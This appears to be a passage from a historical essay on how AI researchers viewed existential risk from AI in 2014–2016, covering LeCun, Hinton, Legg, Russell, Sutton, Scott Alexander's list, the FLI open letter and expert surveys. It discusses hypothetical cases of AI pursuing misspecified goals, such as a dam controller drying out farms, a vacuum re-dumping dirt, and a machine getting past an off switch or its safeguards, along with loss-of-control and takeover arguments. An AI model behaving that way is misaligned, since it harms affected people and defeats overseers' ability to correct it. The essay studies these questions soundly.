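Etzioni offered the only argument that, if correct, would remove the danger at any date. Marginal Revolution's May 2015 round-up, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, quotes him saying that the popular dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He said people assume that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will, but he believed that intelligence and free will are entirely different. LeCun drew the same distinction for Popular Science. In answers on Quora, reported in City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, he said people make this mistake because their only exposure to intelligence is through other humans. He said the will to dominate is human, "and only for certain humans", and that machines would be violent or jealous only if somebody explicitly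 built those traits into them.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A machine will threaten people only if it has a goal of its own that conflicts with theirs.
2. Goals of its own come from a will, and greater intelligence does not produce a will.
3. Engineers have no reason to build a will into a machine.
4. So more intelligent machines will not threaten people.

The second step is plausible, and Bostrom would grant it. The third also has some support. Ramez Naam, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post and had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, asked who would want a self-driving car that has its own opinions, asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods.

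The trouble is in the first step, because a machine can do harm in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it. Muehlhauser answered LeCun with a passage by Stuart Russell, who argues that when a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it sets, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be very bad for them.

A made-up dam shows why this happens. A power company tells a controller to generate as much electricity as it can from 100 units of water a day. Each unit goes either through the turbines or down the old river bed to the farms below, and the instruction does not mention the farms. A unit that goes to the farms is a unit lost to the turbines, so the best plan sends 100 to the turbines and none to the farms. If the company notices and adds a rule that the farms must have 20 units, the controller will send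 exactly 20, and at whatever hour costs least electricity, which may be three in the morning. At no point did the controller choose a goal or bear the farmers any ill will. It left the farms dry because water for them competed with the one thing it was told to maximise. (Where an unmentioned variable does not compete with the objective, the controller has no reason to touch it, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".)

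Naam's point about the car does not answer Russell's argument. Buyers don't want a car with opinions, but they do want one that gets them to the address they typed in without further help, and the argument requires no more autonomy than that. DeepMind's Atari system already had this autonomy, since it chose every move itself in pursuit of a score its makers had picked.

Bostrom considered whether people could avoid the problem by building an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He was not sure this would be safer, since it might contain goal-seeking processes. Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's example of a machine asked whether a DeLorean could be converted into a time machine. To find out, it starts running tests and uses a police computer to impound a suitable car. The example is far-fetched, and an oracle with no connection to a police computer could not do this. Etzioni's argument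 is strongest for systems of this kind, as long as people restrict them to answering questions. The argument then depends on what people choose to build and connect, not on how intelligent the system is.

### Safeguards

LeCun thought that even if a machine could cause harm by pursuing a goal people gave it, its builders were unlikely to be that careless. In his Facebook post he wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. On Quora he said a takeover was not impossible, but that people clever enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be stupid enough to give them "infinite power to destroy humanity". In a later debate with Russell and Bengio, which Parlons Futur reproduces, he said he understood the argument about instrumental goals perfectly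 well, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where such clever people gave their machines "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

This is a serious reply, since engineers would test the dam's controller, see the dry farms and turn a valve. But it is unclear whether they could still do so with a controller clever enough to work out that turning the valve would reduce its electricity output. Some people had asked LeCun what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards. Marginal Revolution quotes him as commenting that most of these people were not AI researchers or even computer scientists, which does not answer their question.

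LeCun could give a better answer, but it works only for some safeguards. If the safeguard is part of the goal, so that the machine aims both to generate electricity and to keep farms well watered, it has no reason to delete the second aim, because doing so would leave the farms worse off by its own reckoning. If the machine aims only at electricity and the safeguard is an off switch or a locked door, the machine gains by getting past it. Russell argues that people will find it difficult to put everything they care about into the goal, because they have to think of every variable first. LeCun's word "moronic" suggests that only a fool would leave one out, but "generate as much electricity as you can" is a reasonable instruction to give a power station.

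MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to sceptics after Etzioni surveyed AI researchers in 2016, cited Chernobyl as a reason not to claim that a powerful technology carries no risk. Chernobyl shows that skilled engineers can have accidents despite safeguards, but it shows little beyond that, because the accident came nowhere near killing everyone. The disagreement between LeCun and Russell was therefore about how hard it is to specify a safe objective and whether people would get a second try. In 2016 nobody had built a system capable enough to test either question.

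LeCun also argued that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing resources, he said, the narrow AI would win because it would devote all of them to the fight, while its opponent would also be trying to take over the world. He labelled this "not being really serious" on Facebook, and Muehlhauser ignored it, but he gave much the same answer on Quora, where he added that a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a human of superior intelligence. They can kill an unprepared human, but humans have generally done well against tigers. The proposal also depends on people recognising the dangerous machine early, and on that machine not already having more computers than the defender. Chess programs beat people because the rules of chess stay the same, but an opponent that can plan broadly would not have to keep to the game the narrow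 AI was built for.

### Hype and harm

Slate Star Codex noted that sceptics in the press kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. The blogger agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. The point about bans was part of the argument that alarm does harm, but the warners of 2014–2015 had asked for research, not a ban.

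LeCun's complaints about exaggeration started before most of the alarm and were aimed mostly at people who oversold AI. His Reddit answers told readers not to be fooled by people who claimed to have a solution to general AI, and to ask them for their error rates on standard collections of images. In 2015 he said that hype comes from people who are "either dishonest or self-deluded" and that it makes life harder for honest scientists. People who fear AI and people who oversell it both assume that very capable machines are close, and a researcher used to denying this to investors will deny it to worried readers as well. Even so, he was gentler with Musk than the newspapers were. He told Popular Science that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was exaggerated "but also misinterpreted".

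In a World Economic Forum article titled *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*, George (2016) warned that media hype should not make people lose sight of what human-level AI could do for humanity. He was running a company that hoped to build such AI. Neither he nor LeCun offered evidence that the alarm had slowed anyone down.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton doesn't fit with either the researchers who dismissed the warnings or the people who made them. He had worked on neural networks for decades and was one of the three researchers who published the 2012 image-recognition result, so if the results themselves were alarming, he should have been among the first to know.

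In November 2014 Hinton too answered questions on Reddit. When a reader asked about abuses of machine learning, he said that technology is not inherently good or bad and that "the key is ethical deployment". He was happy to work for Google, which he thought cared about using the technology responsibly, but unwilling to take money from the "defense" department. He did not mention machines that escape control, though nobody had asked him directly. His comments on the science suggested he thought the current methods were incomplete. He said the usual way of arranging artificial neurons in plain layers was "utterly crazy" as a model of the brain, but had turned out to be amazingly successful. He also guessed that the long-term future would be something most researchers then regarded as ridiculous.

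In 2015 Khatchadourian found Hinton talking with Bostrom at the end of a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", which was later than LeCun's estimate of a few decades. "I am in the camp that is hopeless," he added. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that he believed agencies like the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why he did the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

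So far Hinton is worried about misuse, as Bengio was when he told Knight that he feared military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs more than computers taking over. But Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI, and he said it was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He added that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. This is very close to Bostrom's comparison of people and gorillas.

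LeCun could have objected that parents and gorillas are animals with drives of their own, and that Hinton was making the mistake of judging all intelligence by the kinds we have met. This objection weakens the comparison but doesn't quite remove it. If somebody specifies a machine's goal badly, a less intelligent party still has to notice the error and correct a more intelligent one, even if the machine has no drives.

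Hinton said that the technology was far off and that he doubted people could control it when it came, but he never said that AI risk was unworthy of present worry or work. His date of 2070 therefore does not mean he was calm about the risk, though he was not one of the warners either, since he issued no warning and went on with his research. At the same conference, Bostrom had complained that some people think control is hopeless, others think it will be easy, and both groups conclude they need do nothing now. Hinton's explanation of why he continued also shows that a researcher's willingness to keep building these systems did not indicate whether he thought them safe.

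A dash in the table below marks a claim that the person did not take up in the statements of 2014–2016.

| Person | Deep-learning researcher? | Will never happen | Far off | No useful work yet | No will of its own | Alarm does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes | No | Yes | Talk, but don't act | Yes | Yes, as hype |
| Bengio | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly: no self-improvement in current systems | – |
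| Hinton | Yes | No | Yes, after 2070 | – | No: doubted control | – |
| George and Phoenix (Vicarious) | Doubtful | – | Will not come suddenly | Did none | – | George: yes |
| Etzioni | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Littman | No | Nearly | – | – | Yes | – |
| Horvitz | No | Yes, given precautions | – | No | – | – |

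## The researchers who agreed with the warnings

Geoffrey Hinton doubted that people could control a machine smarter than themselves, but he said so only when a journalist asked. Other practitioners had raised the danger unprompted, some of them years before Hawking and Musk did. Their level of worry varied, and few gave the same reason.

### Shane Legg

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the clearest case among people who built neural networks. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he formed his view more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and took this seriously enough to start a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003.

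He defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, according to the university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The thesis explored AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, rather than neural networks. To predict what comes next, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. After seeing 0101, for example, it gives more weight to a program that repeats "01" than to one that prints 0101 and then only sevens. It then chooses the actions that promise the most reward under those predictions. Nobody could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many possible programs, but it gives researchers an exact idea of what extreme intelligence would mean.

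Legg's warning followed from his definition of intelligence. In the conclusion of his thesis, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that a superintelligent machine could by definition achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments, and so would come close to "absolute power". He added that careful preparation might avert disaster. His argument doesn't depend on any capability result, such as a network learning to recognise cats.

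On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the talk's last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Two years later Legg answered questions from Alexander Kruel, who had begun asking researchers what they thought of the danger for *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, which he wrote as XiXiDu. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he said it might be 5% or 50% if the question meant soon after human-level AI arrived, but he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

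Legg also told Kruel that it was hard to make something safe before anyone understood how it would work, and that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky". This is close to Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. But Legg thought a few theoretical questions were already worth studying, and he wanted much more funding for the subject.

Kruel asked which milestone would suggest that human-level AI was within five years. Legg said that we would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw sensory input and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system met part of the first condition, on seven games, and none of the second. So the result most likely to have frightened an outsider was, for Legg, partial progress toward a milestone he had already described. Other researchers did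 not share his expectations. He told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast.

### Demis Hassabis and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, met Legg in 2009 when both were at University College London. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, places the meeting at a lecture on AI safety. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to grow explosively. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he talked about using the brain as a model for general AI, but his real purpose was to speak briefly with the investor Peter Thiel. Hodson mentions no warning in the talk.

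The first sign of concern is a contract that Google and DeepMind reportedly signed in the year before Google bought DeepMind. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core general-AI technology, whenever it was created. According to TBPN Digest, DeepMind's conditions also ruled out weapons. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) publicly reported the board's existence on 26 January 2014, three months before Hawking and his co-authors published their article.

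The founders may also have wanted the board to keep DeepMind independent. Hodson describes the arrangement as a way to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and a second source told him that all three founders sat on the board. But a ban on weapons does little for a company's independence, and it would be odd to bargain over general AI without thinking it both possible and dangerous. The condition is therefore good evidence that the founders as a group were concerned. It is weaker evidence about Hassabis himself, since *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography, describes Mustafa Suleyman as the founder who most wanted the board.

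Hassabis did not want the public alarmed. In an article excerpted on a blog (pbokelly, 2016), he encourages discussion of the risks but notes with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped warning of human extinction since the two men met. Musk had received a similar talk. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would make anything about DeepMind's ethics board public. He answered, "We have convened our ethics board", and said that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters. DeepMind never told the newspaper who the members were or what they discussed, so outsiders could not judge whether the board did anything about AI risk.

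### Jürgen Schmidhuber

Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratories in Switzerland and Munich developed the LSTM, a type of neural network that can retain information over long sequences. By 2015 Google, Microsoft and IBM were using it for speech, translation and captions. In March 2015 a Reddit user asked him about the threat from superintelligence during a question-and-answer session. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* quotes his reply that there was probably "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" if they pursued goals of their own.

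Schmidhuber thus conceded most of what Bostrom feared, yet he called himself an optimist. He argued that creatures are mostly interested in others like themselves, so very clever machines would care about other clever machines and not about people. He compared this to how humans, who are much cleverer than ants, kill only the few that get into their houses. He added that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that its oxygen makes many robots rust, so the machines would do better in the asteroid belt.

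The comparison with ants is not very reassuring, because builders pave over anthills without any interest in the ants. The machines would also have to start on Earth, and until they left they would need the same land and electricity as people.

The reader reminded Schmidhuber that he had earlier said all attempts to guarantee friendly AI "seem doomed", because once somebody published a recipe for a self-improving machine, many users would give it different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. He had in mind a Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change serves its original goal. A careful builder could therefore give the machine a good goal and expect it to keep that goal, but could not control the goals other builders chose. Asked whether he still believed this, Schmidhuber said that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come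 from other humans.

Unlike Bengio, he expected the recent results to lead to major advances soon. He thought the field might be in the "ignition phase" of an explosion, and that in twenty years a small portable device might have the raw computing power of a human brain. But he did not think the ideas were new. He said his team had beaten people at an image-recognition contest in 2011 with basic methods that were all at least two decades old. He had wanted to build an artificial scientist much cleverer than himself since he was about fifteen. He had probably discussed the danger before March 2015, since *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* lists a conversation with him among Kruel's interviews.

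Schmidhuber and Legg did not reach their views independently. Schmidhuber co-advised Legg's thesis, and the main adviser was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI. Schmidhuber joked on Reddit that DeepMind had become "some sort of retirement home" for his former students. So the neural-network builders who took the danger seriously came largely from one small circle, which had set out to build general AI when most of the field had given up on it.

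### Stuart Russell in February 2014

Russell did not build deep networks, but as co-author of the standard AI textbook he knew the field as a whole better than most. He talked to GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, two months before the article in The Independent and four months before Bostrom's book came out. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), show that he already knew Bostrom's work, since he used Bostrom's "paperclip argument", about a machine that harms people while making as many paperclips as it can.

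Russell said that the reasons for putting off the subject were weaker than they had been five or ten years earlier. Progress in many branches of AI had accelerated, designers of autonomous systems had made advances, and a company could earn billions from a slight improvement in an algorithm. He added that concern among people outside AI had risen over the last few years "as the speed of new developments has increased". His remarks are the most direct support from an AI expert at the time for the idea that results set off the alarm. But he named no specific result, and the notes do not mention neural networks.

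Russell worried that nobody knew how to write down what people value in a form that a machine could use. He saw progress as a reason to start working on this right away, not as the source of the danger. Training a machine by reward doesn't avoid the difficulty, he said, because someone still has to define when the reward comes. This is easy in an Atari game, which keeps score. A machine that runs a hospital has no such score, and a bad substitute, such as the number of patients discharged each day, might lead it to send sick people home.

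Russell had raised the long-term question well before deep learning succeeded. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in AI did not care to think about the long-term effects of major advances. He also had explanations for his colleagues' reluctance in 2014.

He proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers to work out a technical framework. He expected that publishing the framework and the first useful results would take a few years, after which government agencies might fund a full programme. The conference in Puerto Rico took place ten months later, and Musk's $10 million followed within two weeks.

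### Scott Alexander's list

On 22 May 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, published a list of AI researchers who took AI risk seriously. He was replying to Popular Science, Fusion and Marginal Revolution, which he thought had quoted the same few sceptics, including Ng and LeCun, without asking whether anyone disagreed. He included only professors at good universities with many highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry. Each had to have publicly stated a firm view, more than once, on "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

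The "and/or" means that people can be on the list because they expect very fast progress, think the subject deserves study, or fear a catastrophe. The list includes Alan Turing, I. J. Good, and ten people who were alive in 2015. Not all ten agreed with the warnings.

Besides Russell and Legg, two researchers clearly agreed with the warnings. Steve Omohundro, who had worked on machine learning and computer vision at the University of Illinois, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that all advanced AI systems are likely to develop certain drives whatever their makers want. Bostrom later called these instrumental goals. David McAllester, of a computer-science institute in Chicago, said that machines able to design better machines would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". When the main professional body of AI researchers held its sceptical panel in 2008–09, he chaired the part on long-term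 control. He argued that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had told him it would take between five and five hundred years, and McAllester concluded that such uncertainty made it prudent to think about the problem.

Murray Shanahan, the professor of robotics who answered Ng at the NIPS symposium, held views close to those of these two. Alexander relied on the publisher's description of Shanahan's then-forthcoming book, which calls the singularity both an "existential threat" and an "existential opportunity". According to the description, the reason for concern is that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very rapid. Russell had already suggested to GiveWell in February 2014 that it consult Shanahan.

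Andrew Davison, who worked on robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the idea of a singularity "very seriously" since 2006, partly because he had read Kurzweil and partly because of progress in his own field. Recent results had therefore unsettled at least one practitioner, but those results came from statistical methods and faster processors, years before the 2012 contest. Davison thought scientists and the public should be discussing the subject and said he was not "in the super-optimistic camp", a milder position than predicting disaster.

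Hutter, Legg's adviser, wrote in 2012 about a society of intelligent programs that compete for computing power. He expected competition to favour ever more intelligent programs, and thought the value of an individual life might suddenly drop, "with drastic consequences". Hutter was trying to work out what such a society would be like, and in the passage Alexander quotes he doesn't ask anyone to prevent it.

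### Sutton and Moravec

Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, fits least well among the researchers who agreed with the warnings. According to the bookseller's description of his book *Robot*, which Alexander quotes, machines will reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. In the same description, Moravec "embraces" the end of human domination and regards robots as our evolutionary heirs. He therefore counts as an expert who expected superintelligence soon, but not as one who shared Hawking's fear. People who fear the machines may, however, find his attitude alarming.

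Richard Sutton was closer to deep learning. He had discovered temporal difference learning, in which a system corrects an earlier prediction using a later one. DeepMind's Atari system learned this way. In January 2015, at the Future of Life Institute's conference, Sutton said there was "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within the lifetimes of the people in the room. He said the machines would not be under human control and would both compete and cooperate with people.

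But Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Russell's. Russell wanted to find out how to keep such machines under control, while Sutton thought that trying to control them would make them enemies. He warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He thought people should set up social, legal and political arrangements so that the change worked out well, and added that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important.

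AI risk, as defined earlier, has two parts: people lose control, and the results are catastrophic. Sutton was confident that people would lose control. Whether he accepted the second part depends on whether humans becoming less important counts as a catastrophe, and he spoke of that change as something to manage rather than stop. It is fair to count him among the eminent researchers who thought machines might escape control, but his remarks do not settle whether he agreed with Hawking that this could end the human race.

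### How deep the disagreement went

Alexander argued that the sceptics and the worried both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban research, so he did not think his list showed a field split in two. His best evidence was LeCun's statement that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s. Horvitz had similarly told the American broadcaster NPR that even a small chance of some of these scenarios made it worth investing time and effort.

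Two days later the Future of Life Institute recommended the list to its readers. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summed it up by saying that AI researchers agree "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". This was too broad, since Etzioni thought the subject too remote to think about productively, and Ng did not endorse long-term safety research until December. Alexander acknowledged serious disagreement about how quickly people had to act. He thought it depended mostly on whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could deal with the problem when it came.

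### Dates and reasons

The table adds Hassabis to Alexander's ten. Each date marks the person's first known expression of concern or, for those who were not concerned, their first known statement on the subject.

| Period | Person | First known statement | Reason or expectation | Feared catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Moravec | *Robot*, 1999 | Machines will surpass people by 2050 | No, welcomed it |
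| Before 2012 | Davison | 2006, by his own account | Kurzweil; progress in robot vision | Unclear |
| Before 2012 | Legg | Thesis, June 2008 | Superintelligence would have near-absolute power | Yes |
| Before 2012 | Omohundro | Paper, 2008 | Advanced systems share dangerous drives | Yes |
| Before 2012 | McAllester | Panel, 2008–09 (his quoted warnings are undated) | Nobody can predict the date | Yes |
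| 2012 or later | Hutter | Paper, 2012 | Competition among programs | Unclear |
| 2012 or later | Hassabis | Terms of sale, 2013; public in January 2014 | Not stated; control of general AI | Partly |
| 2012 or later | Russell | February 2014; workshop in the late 1990s | Values are hard to specify; progress is faster | Yes |
| 2012 or later | Sutton | Talk, January 2015 | Machines will not be under human control | Expected loss of control |
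| Unknown | Schmidhuber | Some time before March 2015 | No lasting control is possible | No, an optimist |
| Unknown | Shanahan | By February 2014 | Superintelligence may follow quickly | As one possibility |

Three of the four who plainly feared a catastrophe had taken up the subject before the image-recognition result of 2012. Russell took it up later, but he had been asking about long-term effects since the 1990s. Only Davison, Omohundro and Russell mentioned the speed of progress among their reasons, and two of them did so before deep learning took off. Omohundro wrote in 2008, before the Atari system existed, that rapid progress might soon make the problem critical. Russell called progress rapid in 2014, but people had been saying that about AI for years, so he wasn't necessarily referring to deep learning.

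A person's first known statement of concern shows only that they were concerned by that date. Further searching can move someone from "2012 or later" to "before 2012", as may well happen with Schmidhuber, but never in the other direction. For this reason, the table understates how many people became concerned early.

Alexander's way of choosing people creates the opposite bias, toward those with long-standing concerns. He wanted several strong statements from each person, and someone who had been thinking about superintelligence since 2006 had had far more time to make them than someone convinced by the Atari system in 2014. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were now "privately thinking" that the field must take the issue very seriously. If he was right, any list of public statements would leave out these people, whom recent results might have persuaded.

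Alexander was also not neutral. He had cared about AI risk since about 2007, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute helped him with the list. This is no reason to doubt that the quotations are authentic, and they are enough to refute the claim that no real expert was worried. But they can't show how common the worry was, because he collected only one side and did not count the people he left out.

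One reader of the blog suspected a further bias. He wrote that a surprising number of astrophysicists believe there is or was life on Mars, perhaps because people who hope for such things are more likely to become astrophysicists. This fits Legg, who went back to university because of his forecast. It helps explain why many people in AI expect it to succeed, but not why some of them expect success to be dangerous, since few people choose a career hoping for a bad outcome. Alexander replied that critics could not reject researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant without ruling out everybody. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it would apply equally to Ng and LeCun, whose calm views the newspapers had treated as expert testimony.

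## How many AI researchers were unworried

Scott Alexander's list showed that some eminent researchers were worried, but not whether most of Ng's and LeCun's colleagues shared their views. Two other kinds of evidence cover more people. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, released in January 2015, by the time a journal printed it, and a handful of surveys collected researchers' views anonymously.

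### The open letter

AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the names of its earliest signatories, a little over a hundred people. They include LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni, as well as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who had built the 2012 image-recognition network with Krizhevsky and Hinton. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom also signed.

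People who contradicted one another in the newspapers could all sign the letter because it committed them to very little. The signatories said that AI was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter contains no dates and no mention of superintelligence, extinction or people losing control. The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

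Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the longer document attached to the letter, began with short-term subjects. The first was forecasting which jobs machines would take, which was Ng's own concern, followed by legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The short-term subjects also included badly specified goals, with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Only then did they discuss machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that if the chance of such machines in the foreseeable future was more than negligible, some research was worth funding now, as home insurance is worth buying against a fire that will probably never happen.

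LeCun could sign this without changing his mind, because he already thought that the danger was very far off but that people should think about it. Etzioni signed too, although later that year he told Khatchadourian that the subject was too remote to think about productively. He had long supported safety research on the machines people were actually building. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld, another early signatory, wrote that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".

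In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell said they did not know whether the signatories had meant to endorse research on loss of control, but they saw reason for concern either way. If the signatories did mean it, well-placed experts thought the problem worth studying. If they did not, they had signed without comment, and the people best able to examine the danger were probably not examining it. Because GiveWell saw reason for concern whatever the signatories believed, its argument can't show what they believed. The second case also leaves out researchers who had thought about the danger, put it aside for the present, and signed because they wanted safer cars.

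Ng is not among the early signatories that AI Magazine printed. He may have signed later, and his absence would prove little even if he didn't, because Sutton, Schmidhuber, Hutter, McAllester and Moravec, half of Alexander's ten living researchers, are also missing.

The signatories also explained why they were writing then, citing "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification and other tasks. They said that progress made it timely to study how AI could benefit society. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio thus publicly agreed that recent results called for more research on AI's reliability and social effects, though a person can want such research without being afraid of AI.

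### The most-cited researchers and the believers in general AI

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, after the image-recognition result but before Hawking, Musk and Gates warned about AI. The recipients came from four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended two Oxford conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549, 170 (31%) answered.

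Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They then estimated how soon superintelligence would follow, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table compares the two groups that differed most.

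| | General-AI conferences | 100 most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 72 of 111 (65%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| Even chance of human-level AI (median) | 2040 | 2050 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that (median) | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | 90% | 50% |
| Good or extremely good outcome (mean) | 53% | 60% |
| Bad outcome (mean) | 12% | 13% |
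| Extremely bad outcome (mean) | 24% | 8% |

The 2040 date that people quoted in 2015 as the view of AI researchers is the median for all four groups together. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors said 2050. LeCun's "another few decades" was therefore about average for a prominent researcher, though it looks late beside 2040.

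The most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, a third of the conference-goers' figure. But the mean doesn't show how many of the 29 were worried. If three of them had said 80% and the other 26 had said zero, it would also have been about 8%. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell later reported in MIT Technology Review that more than half of the most-cited respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%. So worry was fairly widespread among those who replied.

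The other 71 did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. Müller and Bostrom told them in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, and gave its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", which could have put off anyone who thought the dangers imaginary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, wrote back that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom chose 17 of the non-respondents at random and urged them by email to reply. Two did, and both expected human-level AI sooner than the rest of their group had, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

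Müller and Bostrom also cite a poll from 1972, in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about, among other things, the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie gave no further details, so the poll is weak evidence. Still, computer scientists were already divided about this risk forty years before deep learning took off, so the disagreement did not depend on deep learning.

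### Machine-learning authors in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey that came closest to polling deep-learning researchers. In May and June 2016, it invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, which made people less likely to respond because they had strong views on it. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions.

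One question concerned Russell's argument about badly specified goals. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints the full wording. Respondents read that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", followed by Russell's reasoning about variables that a system will push to extreme values and a comparison with King Midas. The question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" They answered:

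- not a real problem: 11%
- not an important problem: 19%
- a moderately important problem: 31%
- a very important problem: 34%
- among the most important problems in the field: 5%

(Grace and colleagues omit the "very" in their own table.) Seventy per cent therefore thought the problem at least moderately important. Unlike most newspaper readers, they were shown a version of the argument that ruled out evil robots in its first sentence.

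Asked next how valuable it was "to work on this problem today" compared with other problems in the field, 63% of respondents said less or much less valuable, 28% said as valuable, and only about 8% said more. The common view was that Russell was right about the problem but that there were better things to work on for now. This is close to Bengio's position and some way from Etzioni's and Ng's early statements. 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

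Respondents also divided 100% probability among good and bad outcomes if a machine could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability was 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Katja Grace found it notable that scientists put a one in twenty chance on their own field ending so badly, though she added that they might be misusing small probabilities. People do use 5% to mean "unlikely", but someone sure that the danger was imaginary could have written zero.

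When asked to compare the two halves of their careers, 67% of these researchers said progress had been faster in the second half, and 10% said it had been faster in the first. The typical career was only six years long, so the second half began in about 2013, when deep learning was spreading. Although most had noticed the acceleration, the researchers gave such a machine only a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years.

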